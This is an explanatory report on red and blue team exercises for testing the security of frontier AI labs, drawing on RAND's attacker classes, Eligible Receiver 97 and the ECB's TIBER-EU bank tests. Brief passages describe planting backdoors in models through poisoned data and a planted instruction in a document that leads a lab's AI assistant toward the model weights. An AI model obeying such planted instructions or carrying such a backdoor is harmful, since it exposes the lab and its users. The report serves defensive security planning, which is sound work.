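# Red team and blue team exercises for testing the security of frontier AI labs

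## What an AI lab has to protect, and what red and blue teams do

A red team exercise is an authorised attack on an organisation. The red team tries to break in as a real adversary would, while the blue team tries to prevent, detect and respond to the attack. The organisation then fixes the weaknesses the red team found, ideally before a real attacker finds them. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and financial firms have used such exercises for years. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, began using them more recently and publish little about them.

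### What a frontier lab holds

Most lists of a lab's assets begin with the model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND, they "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), but anyone who copies the weights gets the model for almost nothing. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. Nine months into his job as head of information security at the AI company Anthropic, Jason Clinton spent almost half his working time protecting "that one file", as he put it in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM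 model weights*.

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). However, a theft could have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by when they are used. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, improve the main training run. Others improve a model after that run or make the finished model cheaper to operate. According to the paper, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

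Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen insight doesn't, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this method before publication could have used it to make each later language model more usable. Insights are also harder to protect than weights, because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are very short. Participants in a RAND workshop in May 2025 thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party.

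A lab also holds training data, computing clusters and models that it has not released. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), meant for labs that must withstand attacks by the most capable states, counts a model's inputs and outputs among the critical assets. An attacker who can alter the inputs may be able to alter the model, and a rival who collects enough outputs can train an imitation on them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues also expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from labs using them for internal research, and less from selling access to customers. If they are right, the model most worth stealing may be one the lab has not released.

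### From staff and chips to a model in use

The development pipeline leads from a lab's staff and suppliers to a deployed model. For example, a lab with 800 employees might rent its computing from a data-centre company. Before any training starts, the lab hires researchers and contractors and gives them accounts. The data-centre company installs racks of AI chips, and the lab runs a lot of third-party software on them. The lab then gathers text, code and images, partly from the public internet, and filters them.

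Next, in a long run called pretraining, the cluster adjusts the weights until the model predicts its data well. In post-training, the lab teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Staff then test the model, and for a while only they use it, perhaps to help write the code for its successor. At release, the lab copies the weights to the machines that answer customers' requests and adds filters and monitoring.

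An attacker can enter this chain far from where the damage appears. A web page that the lab collected in the data stage may change how a model behaves months later. Thiergart and colleagues therefore compare outside data to hardware components, because both come from upstream sources and can carry an attack. Their draft divides the defence of a lab into five areas: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain.

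Security specialists sort the possible damage by the property that the victim loses.

- **Confidentiality** means that secrets stay secret. A lab loses it when someone steals the weights.
- **Integrity** means that data and systems remain as their owners intended. A lab loses it when someone plants a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
- **Availability** means that systems work when people need them. A lab loses it when an attack disables a data centre.

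In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use much the same examples and judge how well the industry protects each property. They consider availability the best protected, because companies lose revenue and customers during outages. That reasoning fits the public service better than the training cluster, whose failures customers don't see. They think confidentiality has had some attention and integrity too little. They also point out that security tools can flag a changed line in ordinary software, whose instructions programmers write, but a model learns its behaviour from data, so poisoned examples leave no changed line to find. A lab still has a sound model after a theft, but after undetected tampering it may keep selling and building on a compromised one, to the attacker's benefit.

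### The two teams

NIST, the American standards institute, keeps a glossary with official definitions. Under NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a red team is a group with authority to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. It has two things to demonstrate: what a successful attack would do, and which defences work. The blue team defends the enterprise against these mock attackers over a significant period, in realistic working conditions and under rules that a neutral group monitors. (NIST also records another use of "blue team", for specialists who review a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. In an exercise the word means the defenders.)

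*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. RAND kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the American government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, began sending red teams against classified computer systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the exercises expanded from computers to include buildings and people, so a red team might also test door controls or try to deceive staff.

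### Five ways to examine one lab

A red team exercise is easy to confuse with four other kinds of examination. Suppose that several things are wrong at the imagined lab:

- A contractor left the data-centre company in spring, and his account still works.
- The software that starts training runs lets any user who has logged in read the weights of an unreleased model.
- An alarm goes off when somebody moves a very large file, but nobody reads it at weekends.
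- Lab policy requires two people to approve each copy of the weights, and in practice one person often does it alone.
- The public website exposes customers' billing details.
- The chatbot on that website, if a user phrases the request cleverly, explains how to make a dangerous substance.

**A penetration test** of the training software would probably find the readable weights. Several of NIST's definitions of *penetration testing* describe assessors who work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. If the lab has named only the training software, the testers will not look into a former contractor's account at another company or ask who reads alarms on a Sunday. The European Central Bank (ECB) similarly says in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing financial firms, that penetration tests give a detailed picture of technical faults, often in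 one isolated system, but do not simulate a targeted attack on a whole organisation.

**A red team exercise** would start from an aim, such as getting a dummy file that stands in for the real weights out of the lab. The red team could use any route that its written rules of engagement allow. It might combine the old account, the readable folder and the unread alarm into a single path, although none of the three looks disastrous alone. The exercise would also show whether the blue team noticed. Under the ECB's framework, the blue team gets no warning and only a small control team knows about the test. But the red team would have no reason to look at the chatbot or the billing details, and it would ignore any hole in the training software that it did not need. A test's name doesn't reliably show which kind of test it was. EU financial law, for example, calls its version of this full-scale exercise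 "threat-led penetration testing".

**An audit** is a structured process that checks an organisation's present or past behaviour against principles, regulations or norms (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020). Auditors at the imagined lab would read the approval records and discover that one person had been copying weights alone. They would not attack anything, and they could miss a fault that no rule covers.

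**A bug bounty** is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws and follow published rules. Brundage and colleagues contrast it with red teaming, which mostly uses an organisation's own resources. A bounty might well turn up the billing flaw, because many outsiders can look at a public website. But they have no access to the training software, and most bounty rules don't permit them to look for it.

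**Model red-teaming** would find the chatbot's dangerous answer. The testers converse with a model and try to make it produce something harmful or wrong. Their results do not show whether somebody could steal the model. A thief could even undo their work by removing the refusals that the lab added in response to it.

### How one term came to mean two things

In AI, "red teaming" first referred to testing organisations. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) borrowed the phrase from computer security in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They described exercises in which experts attack "the systems and practices of the organization", within limits that prevent lasting damage and with an optional blue team. They wanted AI developers to use the method extensively, but asked whether it could detect most serious vulnerabilities or whether there was too much to attack. They also asked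 who should run the exercises, what would motivate them to do so, and how organisations could share the lessons without teaching attackers.

The later ambiguity comes partly from the same report, which described two fields as especially suitable for exercises. One was AI-assisted hacking and defence. The other was adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs and data that make models fail, where the target is a model.

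In 2020 Brundage and colleagues, a larger group with several of the same authors, formally recommended that organisations developing AI run red team exercises and share their tools and best practices. They still defined red teaming broadly, to cover flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system", but their recommendation concerned the risks of the systems that developers build, which moved the emphasis from the lab towards its product. They reported that a growing number of industry labs already had dedicated red teams, though their methods were at an early stage. They also proposed a professional community across companies, but warned that if everyone used the same methods, everyone might miss the same faults and feel safe.

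The narrower meaning took over after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, according to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event to that date. Most work under that name has since looked for flaws in individual models, so a statement that a lab "red-teamed" its new model is not evidence about the lab's own defences unless it also mentions networks, staff or buildings. Majumdar and colleagues regret this narrowing. They want red teaming to question assumptions at every stage of a system's life, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all, and they complain that cybersecurity has also reduced it to a contest.

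### Whether the two belong together

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that model red-teaming should become a branch of the older practice of security red-teaming. They point out that an AI product is a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and that attackers choose the weakest layer. A test of only the model or only the software therefore does not imitate a real attacker. It can also miss failures that arise only when parts that are safe on their own work together.

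Suppose a lab's staff use an AI assistant that reads incoming documents and can open internal folders, and an outsider plants a misleading instruction in one of those documents. A model tester would see that the assistant follows instructions too readily, and a penetration tester would see that its account has too much access. The attacker needs both faults to reach the model weights, so a team that examines only one may underrate the risk.

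Sinha and colleagues base their claim that the two groups work separately on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or preparatory work with the host organisation. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. The review covers only publications, so teams inside companies may cooperate more than it shows. Sinha and colleagues also describe a case where better coordination might have helped. Researchers found a way to extract training data from models and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

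Some people want to keep AI red teaming separate from cybersecurity because they think AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and bounties with their own rules, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and that attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software.

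That last reply applies only when there is an attacker. There is none when a chatbot damages a distressed user's mental health, and Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists for such risks, and chemists or virologists for weapons risks. They also concede that many AI flaws have no known fix, whereas a small code change often repairs a conventional flaw, so the two kinds of finding need different handling. Their case is strongest for theft, tampering and sabotage, the threats that a lab's security exercise is meant to test. An intruder can use the model like any other part of the system, so the red team needs someone who understands it. Other specialists can continue to do much of the remaining work on harmful outputs without making the lab easier to break into.

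## How an exercise is organised

The organisers of a red team exercise choose an objective, appoint a control team and write the rules. They also decide how much help to give the attackers and whether to warn the defenders. After the attack, the attackers and defenders reconstruct what happened, and the organisation fixes the weaknesses and tests the fixes. The two best-documented examples come from outside AI. They are Eligible Receiver 97, an American military exercise of June 1997, and the testing of European banks under the ECB's TIBER-EU framework.

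### Eligible Receiver 97

In the 1990s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, used a series of exercises called Eligible Receiver to test how the Department of Defense planned for and handled crises. The exercise of 9 to 13 June 1997 was the first large one to test the response to an attack on computer networks, according to the Joint Chiefs' declassified briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA) played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces that wanted to change US policy towards their countries. A blue team from several agencies advised on the response. Most participants had no warning, according to *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015).

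The organisers simulated the attacks on civilian power and telephone systems, using weaknesses they had assessed beforehand. The red team then actually broke into many military computers. Documents described in *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) suggest that the exercise also had a physical part, in which role-players hijacked a ship at sea.

The red team could use only software that anyone could find on the internet, and none of the NSA's secret tools. In Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, Richard Marshall, then a senior NSA lawyer, recalled how he got the exercise approved. He had to convince lawyers at the NSA and the Department of Defense, and then the attorney general, that it would not bring down the internet, break the law or reveal how the NSA breaks into systems.

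The red team got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, according to Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, as summarised in SC Media's *Book 'Dark Territory' chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems*. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said in a video made after the exercise that the blue team was "on the run by the third day". He added that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they could have.

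Much of this detail comes from people on the winning side, and censors have blacked out large parts of the official record. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff reached similar conclusions. They found little ability to detect or assess an attack, no structure for coordinating the defence and decision-making too slow to keep up with the attacks. The limit on tools makes these findings more worrying, because a foreign intelligence service would not have followed it. The evidence about the power grid is much weaker, because the organisers only simulated the attack on it and the power companies took no part. A spokesman nevertheless said afterwards that the department had learned hackers could have a dramatic effect on the grid.

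Eight months later, real intruders entered the department's computers through a well-known flaw in an operating system. Officials considered whether a foreign state was preparing a coordinated attack, but the FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs saw the case as confirmation of what the exercise had found. In December 1998 the department created its first joint command for defending networks, which later grew into US Cyber Command. Martelle calls the command a direct result of the exercise, although the real intrusions must have contributed too.

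### The European bank tests

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks that supervisors class as significant to undergo a full-scale test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The TIBER-EU framework explains how to run these tests. Only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and the ECB (2025) tells banks that these override the framework where they differ.

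The tests target the live systems that a bank uses to serve its customers. A threat intelligence company first studies who might attack the bank and what an attacker could find out about it. A red team, usually from another outside company, then carries out the attack. A test manager from the public authority follows the whole test and can refuse to recognise it, for example if someone has cheated or news of the test has leaked. Apart from these people, only the bank's control team knows the details, although the board approves the scope and hears about progress and risks. The blue team is everyone else at the bank and its service providers who might have to respond to the attack.

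The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) estimates how long each phase takes and how much work it requires from the head of the control team.

| Phase | Length | Main work | Hours a week for the head of the control team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 24 weeks | Set the scope, appoint the control team, hire the testers | 4–8 |
| Threat intelligence | 4–6 weeks | Study likely attackers, choose the scenarios | 8–16 |
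| Red team test | 14–15 weeks | Write the attack plan, then attack for at least 12 weeks | 10–30 |
| Closure | 18 weeks | Write reports, replay the attack, plan repairs | 8–12 |

Together the phases take 60 to 63 weeks, or about fourteen months, and the attack may take up only a fifth of that time. The head of the control team spends between 400 and 950 hours on the test. A frontier lab that followed this timetable might replace some of the tested systems before the repair plan was ready.

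### Choosing the objective and the control team

A bank begins by listing its critical functions, the ones whose failure would seriously damage it. The ECB considers ten enough for one test. For each computer system that supports these functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", a result that the red team must try to achieve. The red team can start from any part of the bank's network, including parts unrelated to the flag.

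The bank then chooses at least three attack scenarios. One must threaten the confidentiality of information, one the integrity of data and one the availability of a service. At the imagined lab from the previous section, the red team might try to copy the dummy weights file, alter a marked set of training data without anyone noticing, and stop a training job. The integrity scenario would be particularly useful, since Banerjee and Aarne think AI companies neglect this property. The ECB also lets a bank base one of the scenarios on methods that nobody has yet seen in use. That would suit labs too, because there are few public cases of attacks on them to imitate.

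The objective also determines whose work the exercise tests. In 1997 the organisers gave the Joint Staff's policy planning directorate nothing to do. Byron, a Marine Corps general who worked in that directorate, wrote in *Observation Report* that only four of its officers took an extensive part. When the planners tried to explain what a strategic attack would mean for policy, others dismissed the point as irrelevant to the exercise. A lab could easily make the same mistake by ending the exercise when the dummy file leaves the network, because nobody would then find out how long the lab's executives would take to call the government or shut down a cluster.

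The control team should be as small as possible, but its members need the authority to decide quickly and enough knowledge to see when an attack is becoming dangerous. The ECB recommends a head with direct access to senior management, a deputy, a few experts and one top executive. If suppliers run some of the systems, one or two of their staff can join. The imagined lab would need somebody from its data-centre company, because otherwise that company's guards and engineers might respond to the red team in ways the lab could not control. The control team works separately from the attackers and the defenders. The ECB wants some control team members to receive the most serious security alerts, so that the team knows what the blue team has noticed.

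Members of a control team have to hide the exercise from colleagues while doing their normal jobs. Marshall's preparations in 1997 looked so suspicious that NSA security staff interviewed him as a possible spy. The ECB suggests that members sign a confidentiality agreement, partly for their own protection, and requires everyone to refer to the bank by a code name.

### Rules of engagement and granted access

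The rules of engagement set out what the red team may and may not do in pursuing the objective. For the bank tests, the ECB wants the red team's contract to prohibit bribing, threatening or blackmailing staff, deliberately interrupting a critical function, and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. It also wants the contract to protect the parties from legal claims and specify how the testers will destroy the data they collect.

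The red team adds the details in a test plan, which the control team and the test manager must approve. The plan lists permitted and forbidden techniques, limits on deceiving employees, measures to protect their privacy, and emergency contacts. The testers need the bank's formal consent to enter a building. Before the attack starts, the bank must also make sure it can restore its systems from backups.

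A lab would have to decide how much access the red team may gain to a training run that has been using thousands of chips for weeks. It could let the team gain access to the run's controls but not use them, and have the team carry out the riskier steps on a replica.

The plan also provides for granting the red team some access, so that in a few weeks it can simulate an attacker who has many months. In the bank tests, this may be an account, a device, a connection to the internal network or information about a target. The control team prepares the access in advance so that it can be handed over quickly and without setting off alarms. If the red team has not reached a milestone by the agreed date, it receives the next piece of access and moves on, so that the later defences are tested too. The ECB advises against giving the red team the flag itself or switching off security controls for it.

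Organisers sometimes hold a red team back. Herb Lin of Stanford University told Sobczak that if the attackers in a large military exercise win too quickly, the organisers often restart it with restrictions on them. Lin thought this reasonable, because the armed forces have many other things to practise. But someone who reads only the final report may not realise how much damage the red team could have done. The ECB requires the red team's report to list all access the team was given, and it would make sense to record any restart or added restriction in the same way.

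### While the attack runs

If one route fails, the red team looks for another, and it asks the control team and test manager to approve any change to the plan. The three groups meet at least once a week. The red team logs everything it does so that the blue team can later match its own records to the attack.

Blue team members who notice the attack will treat it as real. The control team should normally let them, since their response is part of what the exercise tests. The ECB wants the control team to step in when defenders are about to shut down critical servers, or when somebody has reported the attack to the police or the supervisor. The head of the control team then pauses the test and resolves the problem, revealing as little as possible so that the test can continue.

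The testers may also come across a real intruder. According to Security Magazine, the 1997 exercise exposed foreign spies already in the military's networks. Such a discovery is one of the ECB's reasons for suspending a bank test. A lab's control team would need to find out quickly which activity belonged to its own red team, most obviously by checking the red team's log. If the testers find a critical flaw, the bank can repair it during the test without telling the blue team why.

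### Secret exercises, announced exercises and purple teaming

A secret exercise shows how defenders behave on an ordinary day. At the imagined lab, defenders will leave the weekend alarm unread only if they do not know about the test. For this reason, the ECB may withhold recognition from a bank whose control team improperly tells the blue team about the test. The practical disadvantages of secrecy are that the organisers have to prevent overreactions and the blue team learns nothing from its mistakes until weeks or months later.

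In an announced exercise, the defenders know roughly when the attack will come, so it tests the defences when staff are prepared. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono proposes testing American AI labs with a scheduled exercise that both teams have about three months to prepare for. The programme is loosely modelled on Eligible Receiver 97, but that exercise tested everyday readiness because it came as a surprise, and a fixed date removes the surprise. At the imagined lab, somebody would probably watch the alarms that weekend. If the red team still got the dummy file out, surprise could not explain the failure. An announced exercise is also safer when a defender's mistake could interrupt an expensive training run.

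In purple teaming, the red team and blue team work together. The red team might copy a file in a particular way and ask whether the blue team saw it. If not, the blue team changes a setting and the red team tries again. This shows which techniques the monitoring tools can detect and helps the staff improve quickly, but it does not show whether anyone would have been paying attention without being prompted.

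An organisation can combine these methods if it runs the secret part first. The updated TIBER-EU framework makes purple teaming mandatory, as DORA's technical standards require, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. Purple teaming normally follows the secret attack. If an employee detects the red team so clearly that the test can no longer stay secret, the bank may finish that scenario as a limited purple team exercise, but only as a last resort.

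The American civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, used a similar order when it tested a large government organisation over about eight months in 2023. CISA's red team first imitated a sophisticated state attacker. Once it had achieved its first objectives, it imitated a wider and often less skilled range of attackers to draw the defenders' attention. The team left the system logs intact, and three of the eight months went to technical collaboration. A lab could use such a sequence to learn how clumsy an intruder would have to be for its defenders to notice, which it can't learn just from knowing that they missed an expert attack.

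### Reconstructing events, repairing and retesting

After a bank test, the red team has four weeks to write a report on which routes worked and which failed, which flags it reached, and why its successful attacks were possible. The blue team then goes through the same steps in its own report and adds what it detected, with log entries as evidence. This second report is due within ten weeks of the end of the attack. The two teams also meet to replay the attack.

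This comparison matters because failures that look alike may need different fixes. If the logs contain no trace of a step, the organisation needs better monitoring. If an alert was raised but nobody read it, as at the imagined lab, the organisation needs to change its staff rota.

The red team must also remove the software it planted, and the bank must change any passwords the testers obtained. The ECB says this should ideally happen after the replay and the purple teaming. The delay helps the teams study the attack, but it may leave weaknesses in place for weeks. If a red team reached a lab's model weights, the lab might prefer to close the route at once and replay the attack from the logs.

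The bank then has up to eight weeks to complete a summary and a repair plan. The test has no pass mark. At the end, the authority certifies that the bank followed the rules, which lets other European authorities accept the test without repeating it. The certificate does not mean that the bank is secure or that it has made the repairs.

Repairs were slow after Eligible Receiver 97. NSA specialists began visiting the affected commands on 23 June 1997, ten days after the exercise, according to the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily censored set of slides. By about the start of July, the NSA had given roughly 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the military's networks, which was still restoring its systems. The NSA expected to finish the list by 1 August. The slides include plans to test the recommended fixes in later exercises.

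According to the final report on the exercise, the department's technical staff was shrinking while the range of networks it had to defend was growing (National Security Archive, *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)*, 2021). Marshall recalled that the department acted on some lessons and postponed others because of policy and resources. In Lin's view, a burst of activity followed the exercise, but then two wars and other priorities took precedence. The teenagers who broke in the following February used a well-known flaw, so the department had not fixed basic weaknesses everywhere, even after a thorough exercise.

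A written standard could make labs commit to repairs before they know what the red team will find. More than 20 leaders and experts from AI companies, government and other fields contributed to *AI Security Priorities*. They ranked a specification for top-tier AI security red-teaming second among the most cost-effective projects in the field, but not among the ten most important. The specification would cover the red team's make-up and permissions, as well as deadlines for repairs and retesting. The paper gives two and four weeks as example deadlines.

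Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to frontier labs, and the paper discloses that such a specification could expand Irregular's market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs that this had biased the paper. The case for deadlines is supported by the slow repairs of 1997 and doesn't depend on who performs the test.

Repair deadlines of two or four weeks would still require a different process from either precedent. The NSA expected to need about seven weeks just to finish its list, and a bank's red team has four weeks to write its report. A lab's red team would have to report serious flaws as it found them, or the lab would have to count the deadline from the day the report arrived. Some repairs, such as replacing hardware or renegotiating a supplier's contract, could still take longer. The lab might then add a temporary barrier within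 the deadline and agree a later date for the full repair.

Testers need to recheck the lab's defences before the next full exercise, which for a bank may be three years away. They also need to test more than the original route. Suppose the imagined lab's red team used the former contractor's account to reach the readable weights folder. If the lab deletes the account, the same attack will fail, but any other stolen account will still open the folder. The testers therefore need to check each repair separately and then try again to get the dummy file out by any remaining route.

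## Which attacker the red team should imitate

A lab that can keep out a hobbyist may not be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so the organisers of an exercise must first decide how strong an attacker the red team should imitate. Readers of the result need to know what they decided. Most writing on the security of AI labs uses the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which has five classes of attacker, operational capacity 1 to 5 (OC1 to OC5), and five matching levels of defence, security level 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5).

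### Five classes of attacker

Each class describes a single operation. The budget covers only what the attackers spend on that one target.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they have at the start | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
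| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the lab | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies on a standard operation |
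| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states on a top-priority operation |

One country can appear in more than one class. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the few operations that matter most to those countries.

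Stronger attackers can also use different methods. RAND asked experts how likely each class would be to succeed with 38 routes of attack against an average technology company with basic security. In the published scores, an OC3 attacker has at most a 20% chance of getting an agent hired, an OC4 attacker has a 40–60% chance, and an OC5 attacker has more than an 80% chance. Nine of the 38 routes have the lowest score for OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text. A red team that imitates OC3 has no reason to try those routes, so the lab learns nothing about them.

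These scores are rough. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the routes. They agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the scores for the strongest attackers are hard to check against real cases.

A single scale also hides some differences between attackers. OC3 covers both a ten-person criminal group with no access to the lab and one disgruntled researcher with extensive access. RAND puts them together because a lab has to invest about as much to stop either, but a red team would need a separate scenario for each. A senior executive is even harder to place on the scale. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need,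 which takes no hacking skill or budget. The dollar figures also date from 2024, and AI models are making skilled attacks cheaper.

### Five levels of defence

A lab is at SL3 if it can probably stop OC3 attackers, and the other levels follow the same pattern. RAND lists security measures for each level, and each level also requires the measures for the levels below it. At SL2, for example, the lab keeps its weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights.

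RAND intended these lists as estimates, not as a standard. A lab could adopt every SL3 measure and still lose its weights to ten professionals because it had set one measure up badly. An exercise may reveal such a mistake when a checklist would miss it. SL3 itself calls for an elite, well-funded outside red team that sees the lab's designs and code and also tests insider threats.

Even a lab that really is at SL4 would still be at some risk, because RAND's definition requires it to stop only "most" OC4 operations. If it stops nine out of ten and faces five in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, assuming the attempts are independent.

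The choice of attacker also depends on the red team's objective. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a lab might reasonably defend its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Their experts thought that even OC1 attackers could obtain insights through exposed passwords or former employees, so an exercise about insights can usefully include a weak attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers to tamper with a model, and think criminals would earn too little from a hidden backdoor to justify the effort. An exercise about tampering should therefore imitate a state or an insider, while one about theft could also imitate a criminal group.

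### What a lab can hire

*AI Security Priorities* says that companies sell red-teaming that imitates OC3 and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. Sella Nevo also writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial testers cannot replicate the techniques of advanced state operations. The two sources are not independent, because Nevo is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities* and the first author of the RAND report that defined the classes. Neither supports the claim with a survey of red-team companies. The claim is still plausible, because RAND's definition of OC5 includes expertise that is not public and access that took decades to build. A state can also bribe and blackmail a lab's staff, which a commercial red team is not allowed to do.

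A $10 million red team contract would match the budget of an OC4 operation and be one hundredth of an OC5 budget. If a skilled tester costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and the company's profit, the contract would cover 25 people for a year. An OC4 operation has 100 people for the same money, or $100,000 each. A state can do this partly because the $10 million excludes everything it already owns. RAND warns that a state's next attack costs it much less than the full price of developing its tools, because it reuses them. The red team has to pay for its tools out of the contract or do without them.

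The gap to OC5 is much larger. A thousand people working for three years put in 3,000 person-years, 120 times the red team's 25. A lab could justify a bigger contract given what its models cost to train, but it might not find enough people with the right skills. Intelligence agencies employ such people, so some proposals would use the agencies as red teams.

### Starting the red team further in

*AI Security Priorities* proposes granted access as a way to imitate OC5 despite this shortage. The lab would give the red team an insider's credentials, entry to its buildings and detailed knowledge of its systems. It would also give the team a position in the network that a real attacker might win with a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. The argument for doing so has four steps:

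1. An attacker has to get through several defences, one after another, to reach the weights.
2. An OC5 attacker would very probably get through the outer ones.
3. The lab can give a weaker team the access that the OC5 attacker would have won by then.
4. From that point, the weaker team faces the same defences as the OC5 attacker, so the exercise tests them fairly.

Labs can reasonably assume that their outer defences will fail. RAND tells labs aiming for SL3 or above to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they are insiders, have zero-days or have studied a system for longer than its developers did.

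Giving the red team access is also a good replacement for having it steal access when the next defence works the same way for everyone. At the imagined lab, any logged-in user can read the weights of an unreleased model. The red team would expose this fault just as well with an account from the control team as with one it had spent six months stealing.

But a stronger attacker is also better at defeating the inner defences. If giving the red team access saves it work that would take an OC5 operation two of its three years, the operation still has 1,000 person-years for the remaining defences, 40 times what the red team has. It may also have further zero-days. The control team could give the red team more access at each barrier, but then the exercise would no longer test those barriers.

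Giving a red team access does not make up for the extra time a patient attacker can take. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes, and an alarm goes off if more than 10 gigabytes leave the network in a day. A red team with twelve weeks to copy a dummy file of that size must move about 24 gigabytes a day, which sets off the alarm. A state that takes a year can stay below the threshold by moving about 5.5 gigabytes a day. The lab could test for this by having the red team move part of the file at the slower rate, but only if the organisers think of it in advance.

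**Unknown techniques** are harder to allow for. RAND expects top states to have methods that security experts have never seen, and gives examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before others discovered them. A control team can copy the result of such a method by opening an account for the red team, but it can't copy the traces the method would leave, because nobody at the lab knows what they look like. The exercise can therefore test whether the blue team notices what an intruder does after getting in, but not whether it would have noticed the break-in.

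**Recruited insiders** have inside knowledge as well as credentials. A researcher who works for a foreign state knows which colleague approves requests without reading them, can invent a believable reason for an unusual experiment and can carry algorithmic insights out of the building in their head. A lab could imitate this attacker more closely by asking a trusted employee to play the traitor, but it still wouldn't learn whether a real employee would accept a bribe or report the person who offered it.

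When the control team lets the red team skip the first steps of an attack, the exercise doesn't test outer defences such as background checks on new staff, software updates, locks and guards, and employees' resistance to deception. The blue team also has fewer chances to catch the intruder. Suppose a full attack takes ten steps and the blue team has a 10% chance of noticing each one. The red team then has a 35% chance of finishing unnoticed. If it starts after the fifth step, that chance rises to 59%.

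An exercise that starts with granted access can therefore make a lab look safer than it is, because the red team lacks the attacker's skill and time, or weaker, because the team skips steps the attacker would have to complete. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The exercise can support a conditional statement, such as "an intruder who already had a contractor's account could reach the weights".

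A lab can learn more by repeating the exercise and giving the red team different amounts of access. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this for attacks on the training process, carried out on replica systems. In the first round, the red team has full access, knows the defences and gets plenty of time. The organisers take away some of these advantages in each later round, until they find the minimum defence that stops the attack. The same method could work for weight theft. If the red team succeeds with an insider's account and fails without one, the lab knows how much depends on protecting those accounts. However, the blue team gains practice between rounds, so it may improve for reasons unrelated to the red team's access.

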